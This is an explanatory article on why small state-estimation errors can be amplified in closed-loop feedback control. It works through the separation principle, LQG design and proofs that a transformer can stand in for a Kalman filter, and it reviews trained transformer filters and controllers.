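# Why approximate state estimates do not guarantee approximate closed-loop behaviour: error amplification in feedback control with learned components

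## How an estimator, a controller and a plant form a loop

Feedback control regulates a physical system by measuring what the system does and adjusting its inputs accordingly. Thermostats, autopilots and the balance controllers of walking robots all work this way. Engineers call the controlled system the *plant*. Its *state* is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determine how the plant evolves. For a pendulum, those numbers are its angle and angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum swinging left through the vertical will move differently from one swinging right.

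Sensors rarely measure the whole state. A robot arm may have sensors for its joint angles but not its joint velocities, and a camera records pixels rather than positions. The sensors' output is called the *observation*. An *estimator* (also called a filter or observer) is a rule that estimates the current state from past observations and actions. The *controller* turns that estimate into an action, such as a motor torque. The plant, estimator and controller together form the *closed loop*.

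In a growing number of systems, the estimator is a neural network trained on recorded data, either to reproduce the true state or to imitate a working conventional estimator. Such a network can match its target closely on the recordings, yet the plant can behave quite differently when the controller uses the network's estimates instead of the target.

### One error, once around the loop

*Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (Raghavan and Singh, 2026) studies a wheeled robot that follows a path. The estimator computes the robot's position and heading from wheel rotation and landmark measurements. The controller picks a command based on the estimated position, the robot moves, the sensors take measurements from its new position, and the estimator updates. An error in the estimate therefore changes the robot's path, which changes the distances and angles at which it measures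 the next landmarks.

A plant with a single number as its state makes the arithmetic visible:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action and the target is $x = 0$. Without any action, the state grows by 20% a step, so it diverges from any nonzero start. The controller is $u = -0.21\,\hat x$, where $\hat x$ is the estimate of $x$. If the estimate is exact, the closed loop is $x(t+1) = 0.99\,x(t)$, and the state shrinks by 1% a step.

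If the state is zero and the estimate is wrong once, by 0.01, the action is $-0.0021$ instead of zero. The next state is then $-0.0021$. The next observation reflects that state, so even a perfectly accurate estimate now describes a displacement caused only by the earlier error. The displacement shrinks by 1% a step and takes about 69 steps to halve. If the same error recurs at every step, it adds new displacements much faster than the old ones fade.

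### Offline error and closed-loop deviation

An engineer can compare estimators in two ways, which can give very different results. The first is to record one run of the plant, feed the recorded observations to several estimators and compare their outputs with each other or with the true state. The difference is the *offline error*. The estimators' outputs cannot affect the recording. The second is to run each estimator in the loop with the same plant under the same disturbances and measure the distance between the resulting state trajectories, which is the *closed-loop deviation*. The *amplification factor* is the largest closed-loop deviation per unit of bounded estimation error.

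A small offline error does not imply a small closed-loop deviation. In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) construct a neural network that imitates a standard estimator. They first prove that the network's estimates stay close to the estimator's, but they need a second proof, with a stability analysis of the whole loop, to show that the resulting state trajectories also stay close. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) describes the same gap in terms of data. A network learns from the states that the plant visited under one controller, and deploying the network changes which states the plant visits.

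### The Kalman filter and the LQG controller

Control theory has an almost complete account of one case, the linear plant with random noise:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + w(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + v(t).$$

The state $x$ is now a vector. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves on its own, $B$ describes how the action affects it, and $C$ describes which combinations of its components the sensors measure. $w$ is a random disturbance to the plant, and $v$ is random measurement noise. Both have zero mean and are independent from one step to the next.

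For such a plant the *Kalman filter*, which goes back to Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, is the linear estimator with the smallest mean-square error. It runs as a recursion:

$$\hat x(t+1) = A\,\hat x(t) + B\,u(t) + L\,\big(y(t) - C\,\hat x(t)\big).$$

The first two terms predict the next state from the model. The bracket, which engineers call the innovation, is the part of the measurement that the prediction missed, and the gain $L$ converts it into a correction. In steady state

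$$L = A\Sigma C^{\top}(C\Sigma C^{\top} + V)^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma = A\Sigma A^{\top} + W - LC\Sigma A^{\top},$$

where $W$ and $V$ are the covariances of $w$ and $v$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the estimation error. Noisier sensors make $L$ smaller and a more disturbed plant makes it larger. Pushing $L$ up to make errors vanish faster has a price. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, design an observer for a pendulum balancing on a cart from the cart's position alone, and one entry of their gain comes out at about 5,500, a number that multiplies any noise in the position reading too.

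The controller has its own optimisation. Choose weights $Q$ on the state and $R$ on the action, and look for the rule that minimises the long-run average of $x^{\top}Qx + u^{\top}Ru$. If the controller could use the true state, the answer would be the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, which is the rule $u = Kx$ with

$$K = -(B^{\top}PB + R)^{-1}B^{\top}PA, \qquad P = Q + A^{\top}PA + A^{\top}PBK.$$

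The *LQG controller* (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) feeds the Kalman estimate into the same rule, $u = K\hat x$.

### The separation principle

It is not obvious that two designs made in ignorance of each other should work together. They do, and the proof for stability takes a few lines. Write $e = x - \hat x$ for the estimation error and subtract the Kalman recursion from the plant equation:

$$e(t+1) = Ax + Bu + w - A\hat x - Bu - L(Cx + v - C\hat x) = (A - LC)\,e(t) + w(t) - L\,v(t).$$

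The action $Bu$ has cancelled, because the plant and the filter both contain it. Substituting $u = K\hat x$ into the Kalman recursion gives the other half:

$$\hat x(t+1) = (A + BK)\,\hat x(t) + LC\,e(t) + L\,v(t).$$

Stacked together, and leaving out the noise, the two equations read

$$\begin{pmatrix} e(t+1) \\ \hat x(t+1) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A - LC & 0 \\ LC & A + BK \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e(t) \\ \hat x(t) \end{pmatrix}.$$

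The matrix is block triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of $A - LC$ together with those of $A + BK$. The loop is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than one in absolute value, in which case the state decays to zero in the absence of noise. This happens exactly when both blocks are stable, so $L$ and $K$ can be chosen independently.

In the one-number plant, suppose the sensor measures $x$ itself, with noise, and $L = 0.7$. This is the Kalman gain when the disturbance variance is 0.56 times the measurement noise variance. Then $A - LC = 0.5$ and $A + BK = 0.99$. Without noise, an initial estimation error of 0.01 halves at every step, regardless of the state, and pushes the state at most about 0.004 from zero.

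Optimality needs a separate argument, which Lee (2026) gives for the continuous-time version in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. The expected cost is the sum of a part that no controller can change and the expected squared gap between $u$ and $Kx$, weighted by $R$. The controller has only measurements, so it cannot make the gap zero for every possible $x$, but setting $u = K\hat x$ minimizes the expected squared gap. The remaining gap depends on the covariance of the estimation error, which the control actions do not affect because $Bu$ cancels in the error dynamics.

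That last step fails when actions influence how much the sensors reveal about the state. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) treats plants whose observations contain a product of action and state. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) works through a plant of this kind in which one input adds to the control cost but does not move the state. The LQR rule sets that input to zero, which makes the state unobservable. The controller then in effect applies a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and the LQG design can even be a local *maximum* of the cost. Non-Gaussian noise does less harm. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) extends the principle to a much wider class of noise, provided that the feedback equations have a unique solution.

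The more important limit for a learned component is that the derivation relies on each line of the Kalman recursion. The zero in the corner of the matrix exists only because the filter contains an exact copy of the plant's $A$, $B$ and $C$. The principle therefore guarantees nothing about a different estimator, however closely its outputs match the Kalman filter's on a recording. Dahleh and colleagues point out that small enough discrepancies in $A$, $B$ and $C$ leave the loop stable, because eigenvalues vary continuously with the entries of a matrix. How small they must be depends on the loop, and the continuity argument gives no bound.

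### Three wrong estimates in the same loop

Replace the Kalman filter by an arbitrary estimator and write its output as $\hat x = x + d$. The linear plant then obeys

$$x(t+1) = (A + BK)\,x(t) + BK\,d(t) + w(t).$$

The estimation error $d$ is an input to the plant. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore treats estimator tuning as part of controller design. If $d$ depends on the observations, as the error of any learned estimator does, it also depends on $x$, which creates a second feedback path through the error. In the one-number plant with gain $-0.21$, the equation is $x(t+1) = 0.99\,x(t) - 0.21\,d(t)$. Three choices of $d$ show what can happen.

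If the estimate is always 0.01 too high, each step adds a push of $-0.0021$ to the state, while the loop removes only 1% of the accumulated shift. The two balance when the state reaches $-0.0021/0.01 = -0.21$, a shift 21 times the error. A short trial would miss most of this shift, because a state that starts at zero moves by only 0.02 in ten steps and 0.13 in a hundred. Lippi derives the general form for a network with slightly wrong parameters inside a stable loop. The steady shift is approximately $(I - \Phi)^{-1}$ times the push per step, where $\Phi$ is the closed-loop matrix, and here $(1 - 0.99)^{-1} = 100$. In this loop, a constant error is the worst that a bound of 0.01 allows, because all its pushes add up, so the amplification factor is 21. An error of the same size that changed sign at every step would move the state by only 0.001.

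This error is *bounded everywhere*, meaning that it never exceeds a fixed size wherever the plant goes. In a stable linear loop, such an error can shift the state by at most the amplification factor times the bound, so it cannot make the state grow without limit. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a work on safe control from estimated states, bases its guarantees on an estimator with this kind of error. It requires a known function of time and initial uncertainty that bounds the estimation error at every moment while the estimate drives the plant. Good accuracy on recorded runs is not enough to establish such a function.

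An estimate that is 10% too small, $\hat x = 0.9x$, has an error of at most 0.01 on any recording in which $|x|$ stays below 0.1, so offline it looks at least as good as the constant offset, and usually better. In the loop, the action becomes $-0.189x$ and the state obeys $x(t+1) = 1.011\,x(t)$, so the state diverges. The divergence is slow at first, and a state of 0.001 needs about 420 steps to reach 0.1.

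Here the error is proportional to the state, so a larger state produces a larger error, which produces a larger state. The *small-gain condition* guarantees convergence if the amplification factors around the loop multiply to less than one. The plant and controller turn an error into a state up to 21 times as large, and the estimator turns a state into an error 0.1 times as large, so the product is 2.1 and the condition fails. For this plant, the loop converges with an underestimate only if the underestimate is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An estimate 10% too large also gives a product of 2.1, yet the loop multiplies the state by 0.969 at each step and converges.

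The last estimate is exact when $|x| \le 1$ and stays at 1 (or $-1$) beyond that, roughly like a neural network whose output flattens outside its training range. The estimator's offline error is zero on any recording inside that range. Above $x = 1$, the action stays at $-0.21$ while the plant's own growth, $0.2x$, keeps increasing, and the two balance at $x = 1.05$. A state of 1.04 still returns to the target, but a state of 1.06 moves away from 1.05, with the distance growing by 20% a step, and passes 2 after about 25 steps. The *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its target, has shrunk from the whole line to the interval between $-1.05$ and $1.05$. A modest disturbance can carry the state out of this interval. For example, a steady push of 0.011 a step, which would cause a harmless shift of 1.1 with an exact estimator, takes the state past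 1 after about 240 steps, and it then diverges.

Such an error is *small only near the data*. Learned estimators probably tend to make this type of error because of how engineers collect recordings. As Lippi points out, an unstable plant needs a working controller during data collection, and that controller keeps the states close to the target. The recordings therefore contain few of the states that the plant would reach if something went wrong.

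### The same estimates with a stronger controller

Suppose the controller's gain changes from $-0.21$ to $-0.3$ and the three estimators stay the same. With an exact estimate, the loop then multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, and the amplification factor drops from 21 to $0.3/0.1 = 3$.

| Estimate | Type of error | Gain $-0.21$ | Gain $-0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x + 0.01$ | bounded everywhere | settles 0.21 from the target | settles 0.03 from the target |
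| $0.9x$ | proportional to the state | multiplies the state by 1.011, diverges | multiplies the state by 0.93, converges |
| exact up to $\lvert x\rvert = 1$, then stuck | small only near the data | diverges beyond 1.05 | diverges beyond 1.5 |

The offline errors on a given recording are the same in both columns because they do not depend on the gain. With the weaker gain, the 10% underestimate is worse than the constant offset, because it makes the state diverge while the offset only shifts it. With the stronger gain, the underestimate is better, because it brings the state to zero. An engineer cannot determine which of these situations holds by replaying a fixed recording without more information about the plant and the controller.

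The amplification factor also accounts for the thresholds in the last row, because divergence begins at each threshold where the relative error reaches one over that factor. The stuck estimate is too small by 1/21 of the state at $x = 1.05$ and by 1/3 at $x = 1.5$.

A stronger gain is not always safer. With a gain of $-2.1$, the loop multiplies the state by $-0.9$ at each step, and the amplification factor is again 21, this time for errors that alternate in sign. A textbook LQR design would choose neither $-0.21$ nor $-2.1$, because every LQR gain for this plant lies between about $-0.37$ and $-1.2$, whatever the weights. The amplification factor then never exceeds 2.2. This bound relies on the plant having one state and the controller acting on it directly. An LQG controller, which is optimal for its noisy measurements, has no guaranteed stability margin, the amount of error in the loop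 that a design can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

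## A transformer in place of a Kalman filter

An LQG loop has no guaranteed stability margin, so replacing its Kalman filter with a neural network could easily destabilise it. Goel and Bartlett prove that a *transformer*, the architecture behind most language models, can nevertheless replace the filter. It can be constructed so that its estimates stay within any chosen distance of the Kalman filter's and, when it drives the plant, the states stay within any chosen distance of those under the LQG controller.

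### One attention block as a filter

A transformer takes in a list of vectors, called tokens. Its attention block scores each token against one of them, the query. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax operation) and outputs a weighted average of the tokens after a linear map. Goel and Bartlett's transformer is effectively a single attention block.

Each of their tokens holds a past estimate and the observation from the same moment, which is all the Kalman recursion needs to produce the next estimate. For a plant without control inputs, this one-step update is

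$$\tilde x(i) = (A - LC)\,\hat x(i-1) + L\,y(i-1),$$

where $\hat x$ now stands for the transformer's own estimates. The block averages the last $H$ updates:

$$\hat x(t) = \sum_{i=t-H+1}^{t} \alpha_i\,\tilde x(i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\beta\|\tilde x(i)-\tilde x(t)\|^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\beta\|\tilde x(j)-\tilde x(t)\|^2}}.$$

The newest update, $\tilde x(t)$, is the query. The weight of an older update falls with its squared distance from the newest one, and $\beta$ sets how sharply. This is a Gaussian-kernel average.

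Attention scores are products of tokens, whereas these weights depend on distances. To show that attention can still compute the weights, Goel and Bartlett expand the squared distance $\|u-v\|^2$ into terms that each multiply a function of $u$ by a function of $v$. If each token contains the number 1, its original entries and all their pairwise products, a single matrix can combine those terms, and the block computes the average exactly. The length of a token then grows with the square of the number of states and observations.

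The tokens don't indicate their order in time, which most transformers need. The network also gains nothing from its memory. As $\beta$ grows, the average approaches the newest update, so the network approximates the Kalman filter by giving almost no weight to anything older.

### Why the estimates stay close

The first step of the proof bounds the gap between the network's output and the newest one-step update. The output is a weighted average, so

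$$\|\hat x(t) - \tilde x(t)\| \le \sum_i \alpha_i\,\|\tilde x(i)-\tilde x(t)\|.$$

The denominator of $\alpha_i$ includes the newest update's own term, which equals 1. Each weight is therefore at most $e^{-\beta r^2}$, where $r$ is the distance of that older update from the newest. An update far away gets a tiny weight, and an update close by does little harm whatever its weight. The product $r\,e^{-\beta r^2}$ is largest at $r = 1/\sqrt{2\beta}$, where it equals $1/\sqrt{2e\beta}$. There are $H$ terms, so

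$$\|\hat x(t)-\tilde x(t)\| \le \frac{H}{\sqrt{2e\beta}} = \varepsilon_1.$$

The inequality holds for any list of numbers that enters the block, regardless of the plant, the noise or the size of the state.

The second step shows that these gaps do not pile up. The Kalman filter's estimate $\hat x^\star$ obeys the same one-step rule, applied to its own previous estimate. Both filters read the same observations, so the term $Ly$ cancels when one subtracts the two rules:

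$$\tilde x(t) - \hat x^\star(t) = (A-LC)\big(\hat x(t-1)-\hat x^\star(t-1)\big).$$

Each step thus multiplies the old difference by $A-LC$ and adds a new gap of at most $\varepsilon_1$. Because $A-LC$ is stable, one can write it as $M\theta M^{-1}$ with $\|\theta\|<1$, where the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. With $\kappa = \|M\|\,\|M^{-1}\|$, summing the geometric series gives

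$$\|\hat x(t) - \hat x^\star(t)\| \le \varepsilon_1\sum_i \|(A-LC)^i\| \le \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_1}{1-\|\theta\|}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $\beta$ yields Goel and Bartlett's Theorem 2. The estimates stay within $\varepsilon$ of the Kalman filter's at all times if

$$\beta \ge \frac{H^2\kappa^2}{2e\,(1-\|\theta\|)^2\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

A scalar plant with $A = 1.2$, $B = C = 1$ and $L = 0.7$ gives $A - LC = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$, so past gaps add up to at most twice $\varepsilon_1$. For a memory of $H = 10$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires $\beta \approx 7{,}400$. The two filters then agree to within 0.1, however large the state becomes.

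### Where the argument breaks in the loop

Goel and Bartlett stress that Theorem 2 does not carry over to the closed loop. The $Ly$ terms no longer cancel, because each filter now drives its own copy of the plant and reads different observations. The difference between the two filters therefore contains a new term, $L$ times the difference between the observations. That term depends on the whole loop, and the usual eigenvalue test for stability does not apply directly because softmax makes the loop nonlinear.

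Their solution is to sweep the nonlinearity into one term. With the controller $u = K\hat x$, the one-step update becomes $\tilde x(i) = (A+BK-LC)\,\hat x(i-1) + L\,y(i-1)$. Write $\delta(t) = \hat x(t)-\tilde x(t)$ for the gap that attention causes. Replacing $\hat x$ by $\tilde x + \delta$ everywhere gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} x(t+1)\\ \tilde x(t+1)\end{pmatrix} = F\begin{pmatrix} x(t)\\ \tilde x(t)\end{pmatrix} + \eta(t) + \nu(t), \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} A & BK\\ LC & A+BK-LC\end{pmatrix},$$

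where $\eta$ collects the effect of attention and $\nu$ the noise:

$$\eta(t) = \begin{pmatrix} BK\,\delta(t)\\ (A+BK-LC)\,\delta(t)\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nu(t) = \begin{pmatrix} w(t)\\ L\,v(t)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The equation looks linear but isn't, because $\eta$ depends on the past in a complicated way. But the first step of the earlier proof still applies to $\delta$, so $\eta$ is a disturbance of known maximum size.

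The LQG loop, with state $x^\star$ and estimate $\hat x^\star$, obeys the same equation without $\eta$. Goel and Bartlett stack the two loops into one system with two copies of $F$ on the diagonal. $F$ is stable because changing coordinates from $(x, \tilde x)$ to $(x - \tilde x, \tilde x)$ turns it into the block-triangular matrix of the separation principle, which is stable.

The proof assumes that both loops start from the same state and the same estimate and meet the same noise. Subtracting one loop from the other then removes the starting values and the noise, and leaves only the accumulated effect of $\eta$:

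$$\begin{pmatrix} x(t)-x^\star(t)\\ \tilde x(t)-\hat x^\star(t)\end{pmatrix} = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} F^{\,t-1-i}\,\eta(i).$$

If the starting estimates differed, an extra term would appear, but it would decay because $F$ is stable. Writing the stacked matrix as $\mathbb{M}\Theta\mathbb{M}^{-1}$ with $\|\Theta\|<1$ and summing another geometric series gives

$$\|x(t)-x^\star(t)\| \le \varepsilon_1\,\frac{\kappa\sqrt{c}}{1-\|\Theta\|}, \qquad c = 2\|BK\|^2 + 2\|A+BK-LC\|^2,$$

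where $\kappa$ is now $\|\mathbb{M}\|\,\|\mathbb{M}^{-1}\|$. This is Theorem 3. The states stay within $\varepsilon$ of the LQG states at all times if $\beta$ is at least $cH^2\kappa^2 / \big(2e(1-\|\Theta\|)^2\varepsilon^2\big)$. The proof uses only the stability of $A-LC$ and $A+BK$. It therefore also covers the $H_\infty$ controller, which has the same form but whose designers choose the gains to limit the damage from the worst possible disturbance.

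### The bound that holds everywhere

The fraction in Theorem 3 is an upper bound on the amplification factor, which is finite for any stable linear loop. The proof works because the bound on $\delta$ keeps the gap at or below $H/\sqrt{2e\beta}$ for every input history, including those that take the plant to states the LQG controller would never visit. This bound does not grow with the state, so in the terms of the small-gain condition, the error path has no gain to multiply with the plant's.

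This also shows that only a short argument separates the two theorems. Suppose a Kalman filter runs alongside the transformer's loop and receives the observations and actions which that loop produces. The proof of Theorem 2 does not depend on where the observations came from, and the known action cancels along with them, so the transformer stays within $\varepsilon$ of this second filter. Its remaining error is then a bounded disturbance to a plant with the stable matrix $A+BK$. Close estimates therefore do imply close states, provided that the estimates are close for all possible inputs.

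Goel and Bartlett call the transformer's controller *weakly stabilising*. Without noise, the LQG controller drives the state to zero, while the transformer's controller is only guaranteed to bring it into a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around zero and keep it there.

### How large β has to be

Return to the plant with $A = 1.2$ and $L = 0.7$, and close the loop with $K = -0.5$. These are genuine LQG gains for some choice of weights and noise levels. The matrix is

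$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.5\\ 0.7 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.5. Its eigenvectors, $(1,1)$ and $(1,1.4)$, point in nearly the same direction, which makes $\kappa$ about 12.3. With $c = 0.5$, the proof bounds the amplification factor by 29, and Theorem 3 requires $\beta \approx 1.55$ million.

The exact factor is much smaller. Subtracting the LQG loop from the transformer's loop and eliminating the estimates leaves, for the difference $z = x - x^\star$,

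$$z(t+1) = 1.2\,z(t) - 0.35\,z(t-1) - 0.5\,\delta(t).$$

Past values of $\delta$ all affect $z$ with the same sign, so a constant $\delta$ is the worst case. It produces a deviation of $0.5/(1-1.2+0.35) = 10/3$ times its size. The calculation through a second Kalman filter gives the same factor, 2 for the estimates times $0.5/0.3$ for the plant.

The first step of the proof is also loose. It bounds the ten weights as if all could take their worst values at once, although they must add up to one, and it includes a term for the newest update, whose distance is zero. For $H = 10$, the largest possible gap is about $0.82/\sqrt\beta$, while the proof's bound is $4.29/\sqrt\beta$.

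| Bound on the gap | Bound on amplification | $\beta$ needed for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $H/\sqrt{2e\beta}$ | 29 (eigenvectors above) | 1.55 million |
| $H/\sqrt{2e\beta}$ | about 13 (best choice of $\mathbb{M}$) | about 0.3 million |
| $H/\sqrt{2e\beta}$ | 10/3 (exact) | about 20,000 |
| $0.82/\sqrt\beta$ (exact) | 10/3 (exact) | about 750 |

The first row depends on how one scales the eigenvectors. Unit-length eigenvectors give 28.5 and 1.49 million. None of this affects the theorem, which needs only some finite $\beta$, but it does make the theorem's $\beta$ a poor guide to how sharp the attention must be.

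Large values also cause rounding errors in practice. At $\beta = 1.55$ million and an estimate of 10, the separate terms of an attention score are about 155 million. Single-precision numbers of that size are 16 apart, so rounding could shift a score by several units and change a weight by a factor of thousands. The bound for all inputs assumes exact arithmetic.

### What happens near zero

The weak form of stability is not just an artefact of the proof. When all recent updates lie much closer together than $1/\sqrt\beta$, the attention weights become almost equal, and the network returns the plain average of its last ten updates. In the loop above, $A+BK-LC$ happens to be zero, so each update is 0.7 times one past observation. Near zero and without noise, the plant therefore obeys

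$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) - 0.035\,\big(x(t-1) + \dots + x(t-10)\big).$$

The correction arrives too late for a plant whose state grows by 20% a step. A small displacement turns into a slow oscillation that grows by about 5% a step until the updates are far enough apart for the attention to separate them again, and the state never settles at zero. With $H = 1$ there is nothing to average, so the network reproduces the Kalman filter exactly and the state converges.

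So in this construction a longer memory makes the filter worse, but the theorem shows that the degradation can be made arbitrarily small. The result settles the original question of whether softmax is compatible with Kalman filtering at all, but it gives no reason to prefer the transformer. Building it requires already knowing $A$, $B$, $C$, $K$ and $L$, because the weights contain $A+BK-LC$ and $L$. Goel and Bartlett also do not address which filter a transformer would learn from data or how well that filter would generalize to new data.

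### Trained transformers on recordings

Other researchers have trained transformers to filter, mostly with a different aim. They want one network that works on many plants without retraining, inferring each plant's behaviour from recent observations. This is called *in-context learning*.

Balim, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on trajectories from 20,000 random linear plants with ten states and five sensors. They then tested it on 1,000 new plants without giving it their matrices. After about 20 steps, it predicted the next observation as accurately as a Kalman filter that knew each plant exactly. It was less accurate on a class of plants in which the effect of old disturbances fades slowly, and when the size of the noise differed from that in training.

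Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, measured the offline error as the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and the Kalman filter's, and found that it shrank as the recordings grew longer. On a two-state nonlinear plant, they compared the transformer with a particle filter, which tracks many simulated guesses of the state. The mean squared difference was 0.99 for a one-layer network and 0.034 for an eight-layer one, and doubling the depth to sixteen layers brought no further gain. When they withheld the plant's matrix and the noise levels, the network still came close to the Kalman filter on plants with two states, but with eight states it did little better than simple regression.

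Results for nonlinear plants are more mixed. *Model-Free Neural Filtering* (Liu, Walker and Jain, 2026) compared six neural networks of about 100,000 parameters each with four classical filters that were given the plants' equations. The table shows the root-mean-square errors of the transformer (a GPT-2 design), the best neural network and the best classical filter.

| Plant | Transformer | Best neural network | Best classical filter |
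|---|---|---|---|
| Falling re-entry vehicle | 0.759 | 0.631 | 0.626 |
| Target tracked by its bearing alone | 226 | 168 | 181 |
| Lorenz 96 (a chaotic model) | 0.099 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| Linked pendulums | 0.233 | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| Planar quadrotor | 16.4 | 5.70 | 0.287 |

In every row the best neural network is Mamba or Mamba-2, which update an internal state at each step much as a Kalman filter does. The quadrotor row stands out because the transformer's error is 57 times that of the extended Kalman filter, which applies the Kalman recursion to a linear approximation of the dynamics. Balim and colleagues reported the opposite ranking for a similar quadrotor, but the two results are not directly comparable because their network was much larger and they drew a new mass and size for each vehicle.

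None of these three studies uses its estimator for control. Liu and colleagues had to cut the quadrotor recordings to 200 steps because the vehicle is in free fall without a stabilising controller. Balim and colleagues named closed-loop control as future work.

### Cartpole and acrobot

Busetto, Breschi and colleagues (2024), in *One controller to rule them all*, presented the first in-context controller for a whole class of plants. Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, applied the idea to two unstable nonlinear plants. The cartpole is a cart that must swing up a pole and balance it, and the acrobot is a two-link arm with a motor only at the elbow. The transformer had to infer the unknown masses and lengths, but not the state, which it received in full. It was first given up to 50 steps of the plant moving without any input,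 and then began controlling it.

On the cartpole, the transformer balanced up to 86% of 100 test plants drawn from the training range. A fixed controller designed for the average plant balanced 78%, and chance could account for part of the difference. On lighter, shorter cartpoles outside the training range, the fixed controller failed on every plant, while the transformer did better than it had within the range. On the acrobot, the transformer succeeded on up to 74% of 50 plants, against 26% for the fixed controller. Success required only that the arm stay near upright for three seconds. An LSTM, an older type of sequence network, matched or beat the transformer on acrobots from the training range.

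The demonstrations came from an expert controller that knew each plant's parameters. In the main experiment, Smith and colleagues added random disturbances to the state while the expert balanced the pole, so the recordings included corrections. The most telling result is that success on the training range fell from 86% to 5% when they trained the same network on undisturbed demonstrations. Those recordings contain few corrections, so the network's small errors soon took the pole into states for which the network had no examples.

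### One network for many LQG loops

The closest trained counterpart to Goel and Bartlett's controller is the transformer in *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (AL-Sunni, Bin Mohaya and colleagues, 2026), which replaces both the filter and the gain. It takes the last 20 noisy observations, the cost weights and the noise covariances as input and outputs the action. It does not receive the plant matrices or its own earlier estimates or actions.

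They trained it on 11.25 million windows of data from simulated LQG loops on 15 plants, such as motors, robot arms and a pendulum, and tested it in the loop on these and 13 others. For each new plant they adjusted a copy of the network on 54 recordings of that plant's LQG controller, so the method requires an existing controller. The median excess cost over the optimum was 0.4% on the training plants and 1.0% on the others. The worst medians were 2.7% for a Segway and 2.3% for a vibrating beam. None of the 6,300 runs diverged, which is good evidence for these plants and starting states, but each run lasted at most 500 steps, or ten seconds. With 225 runs per plant, a divergence rate of about 1% on any one plant could have gone unnoticed.

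Twenty observations are not always enough, even for a perfect network. The LQG action depends on all past observations through the filter. AL-Sunni and colleagues show that the part which a window of $w+1$ observations misses is

$$K\,(A+BK-LC)^{\,w+1}\,\hat x(t-w-1).$$

The part of the estimate that the window misses shrinks as the window grows only if $A+BK-LC$ is stable, and a stable closed loop does not guarantee this. For the plant with $A = 1.2$, the gains $K = -0.5$ and $L = 0.7$ make this matrix zero, so the latest observation suffices. The gains $K = -1.1$ and $L = 1.15$ are also optimal for suitable weights and noise levels, but they make it $-1.05$, which is unstable, so a longer window misses more.

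AL-Sunni and colleagues also give an exact formula for what an imperfect controller costs. Let $\hat x$ be the estimate of a Kalman filter that runs alongside the learned loop and reads its observations and actions. If the state stays bounded on average, the excess cost is

$$J - J^\star = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(u(t)-K\hat x(t)\big)^{\top} W\,\big(u(t)-K\hat x(t)\big), \qquad W = R + B^{\top}PB.$$

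Every deviation from the LQG action along the learned controller's path adds to the excess cost. The training loss measures deviations along the expert's path instead, so AL-Sunni and colleagues treat it as a proxy for the cost, not a bound on it. The estimates of Goel and Bartlett's network stay within $\varepsilon$ of the second filter's on any path, so the formula bounds the network's excess cost by $\|W\|\,\|K\|^2\varepsilon^2$. For the trained network, the formula gives no bound in advance, and it requires the state to stay bounded, which a stability proof would have to establish. AL-Sunni and colleagues leave that proof to future work.

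### Why the trained network has no such guarantee

The same group had first tried the easier problem in which the controller measures the whole state without noise. In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) ran 9,675 closed-loop simulations and saw no instability, with a median excess cost of 0.022% on the training plants. In a 2026 follow-up with the same main title, they looked for a proof. They first derive a bound on the training loss for new expert recordings, but state that it implies neither stability nor a near-optimal cost.

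Like Goel and Bartlett's, their closed-loop theorem treats the network's error in the action as a limited disturbance and derives a bound on the distance from the optimal trajectory. The amplification factor is close to exact. For a one-state plant with $A+BK = 0.7$ and $B = 1$, their formula gives 3.38, and the exact value is 3.33. The theorem differs from Goel and Bartlett's in its error bound, which holds only while the state stays inside some region. The optimal action grows in proportion to the state, so no constant can limit the network's error everywhere.

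The proof must therefore also show that the state never leaves the region. For an unstable plant, the constant that Bin Mohaya and colleagues derive is too large to show this. It is the sum of the largest possible network output and the largest optimal action in the region, and an error of that size could cancel the optimal action completely. The plant would then be uncontrolled, and an uncontrolled unstable plant leaves any bounded region. A guarantee for such a plant would need a much tighter bound on the network's error. The paper does not evaluate the constants for any plant.

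Bin Mohaya and colleagues measure closed-loop performance. For each of 28 plants, they take the largest excess cost in 200 simulated runs as a threshold and count how often 1,000 new runs exceed it. The runs vary the plant's parameters by up to 10%, and the excess includes the cost of finishing under optimal control. For 20 plants, the threshold is below 10% of the optimal cost. For the inverted pendulum, which is unstable, the median excess was 4.4%, but the threshold was 11 times the optimal cost and the largest excess in the new runs was 62 times the optimal cost. With 95% confidence, at most 1.2% of runs drawn in the same way would exceed the pendulum's threshold. This bound applies only to the 500 steps of each run and to the range of plants and starting states from which the runs were drawn.

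## An optimal regulator that tolerates almost no error

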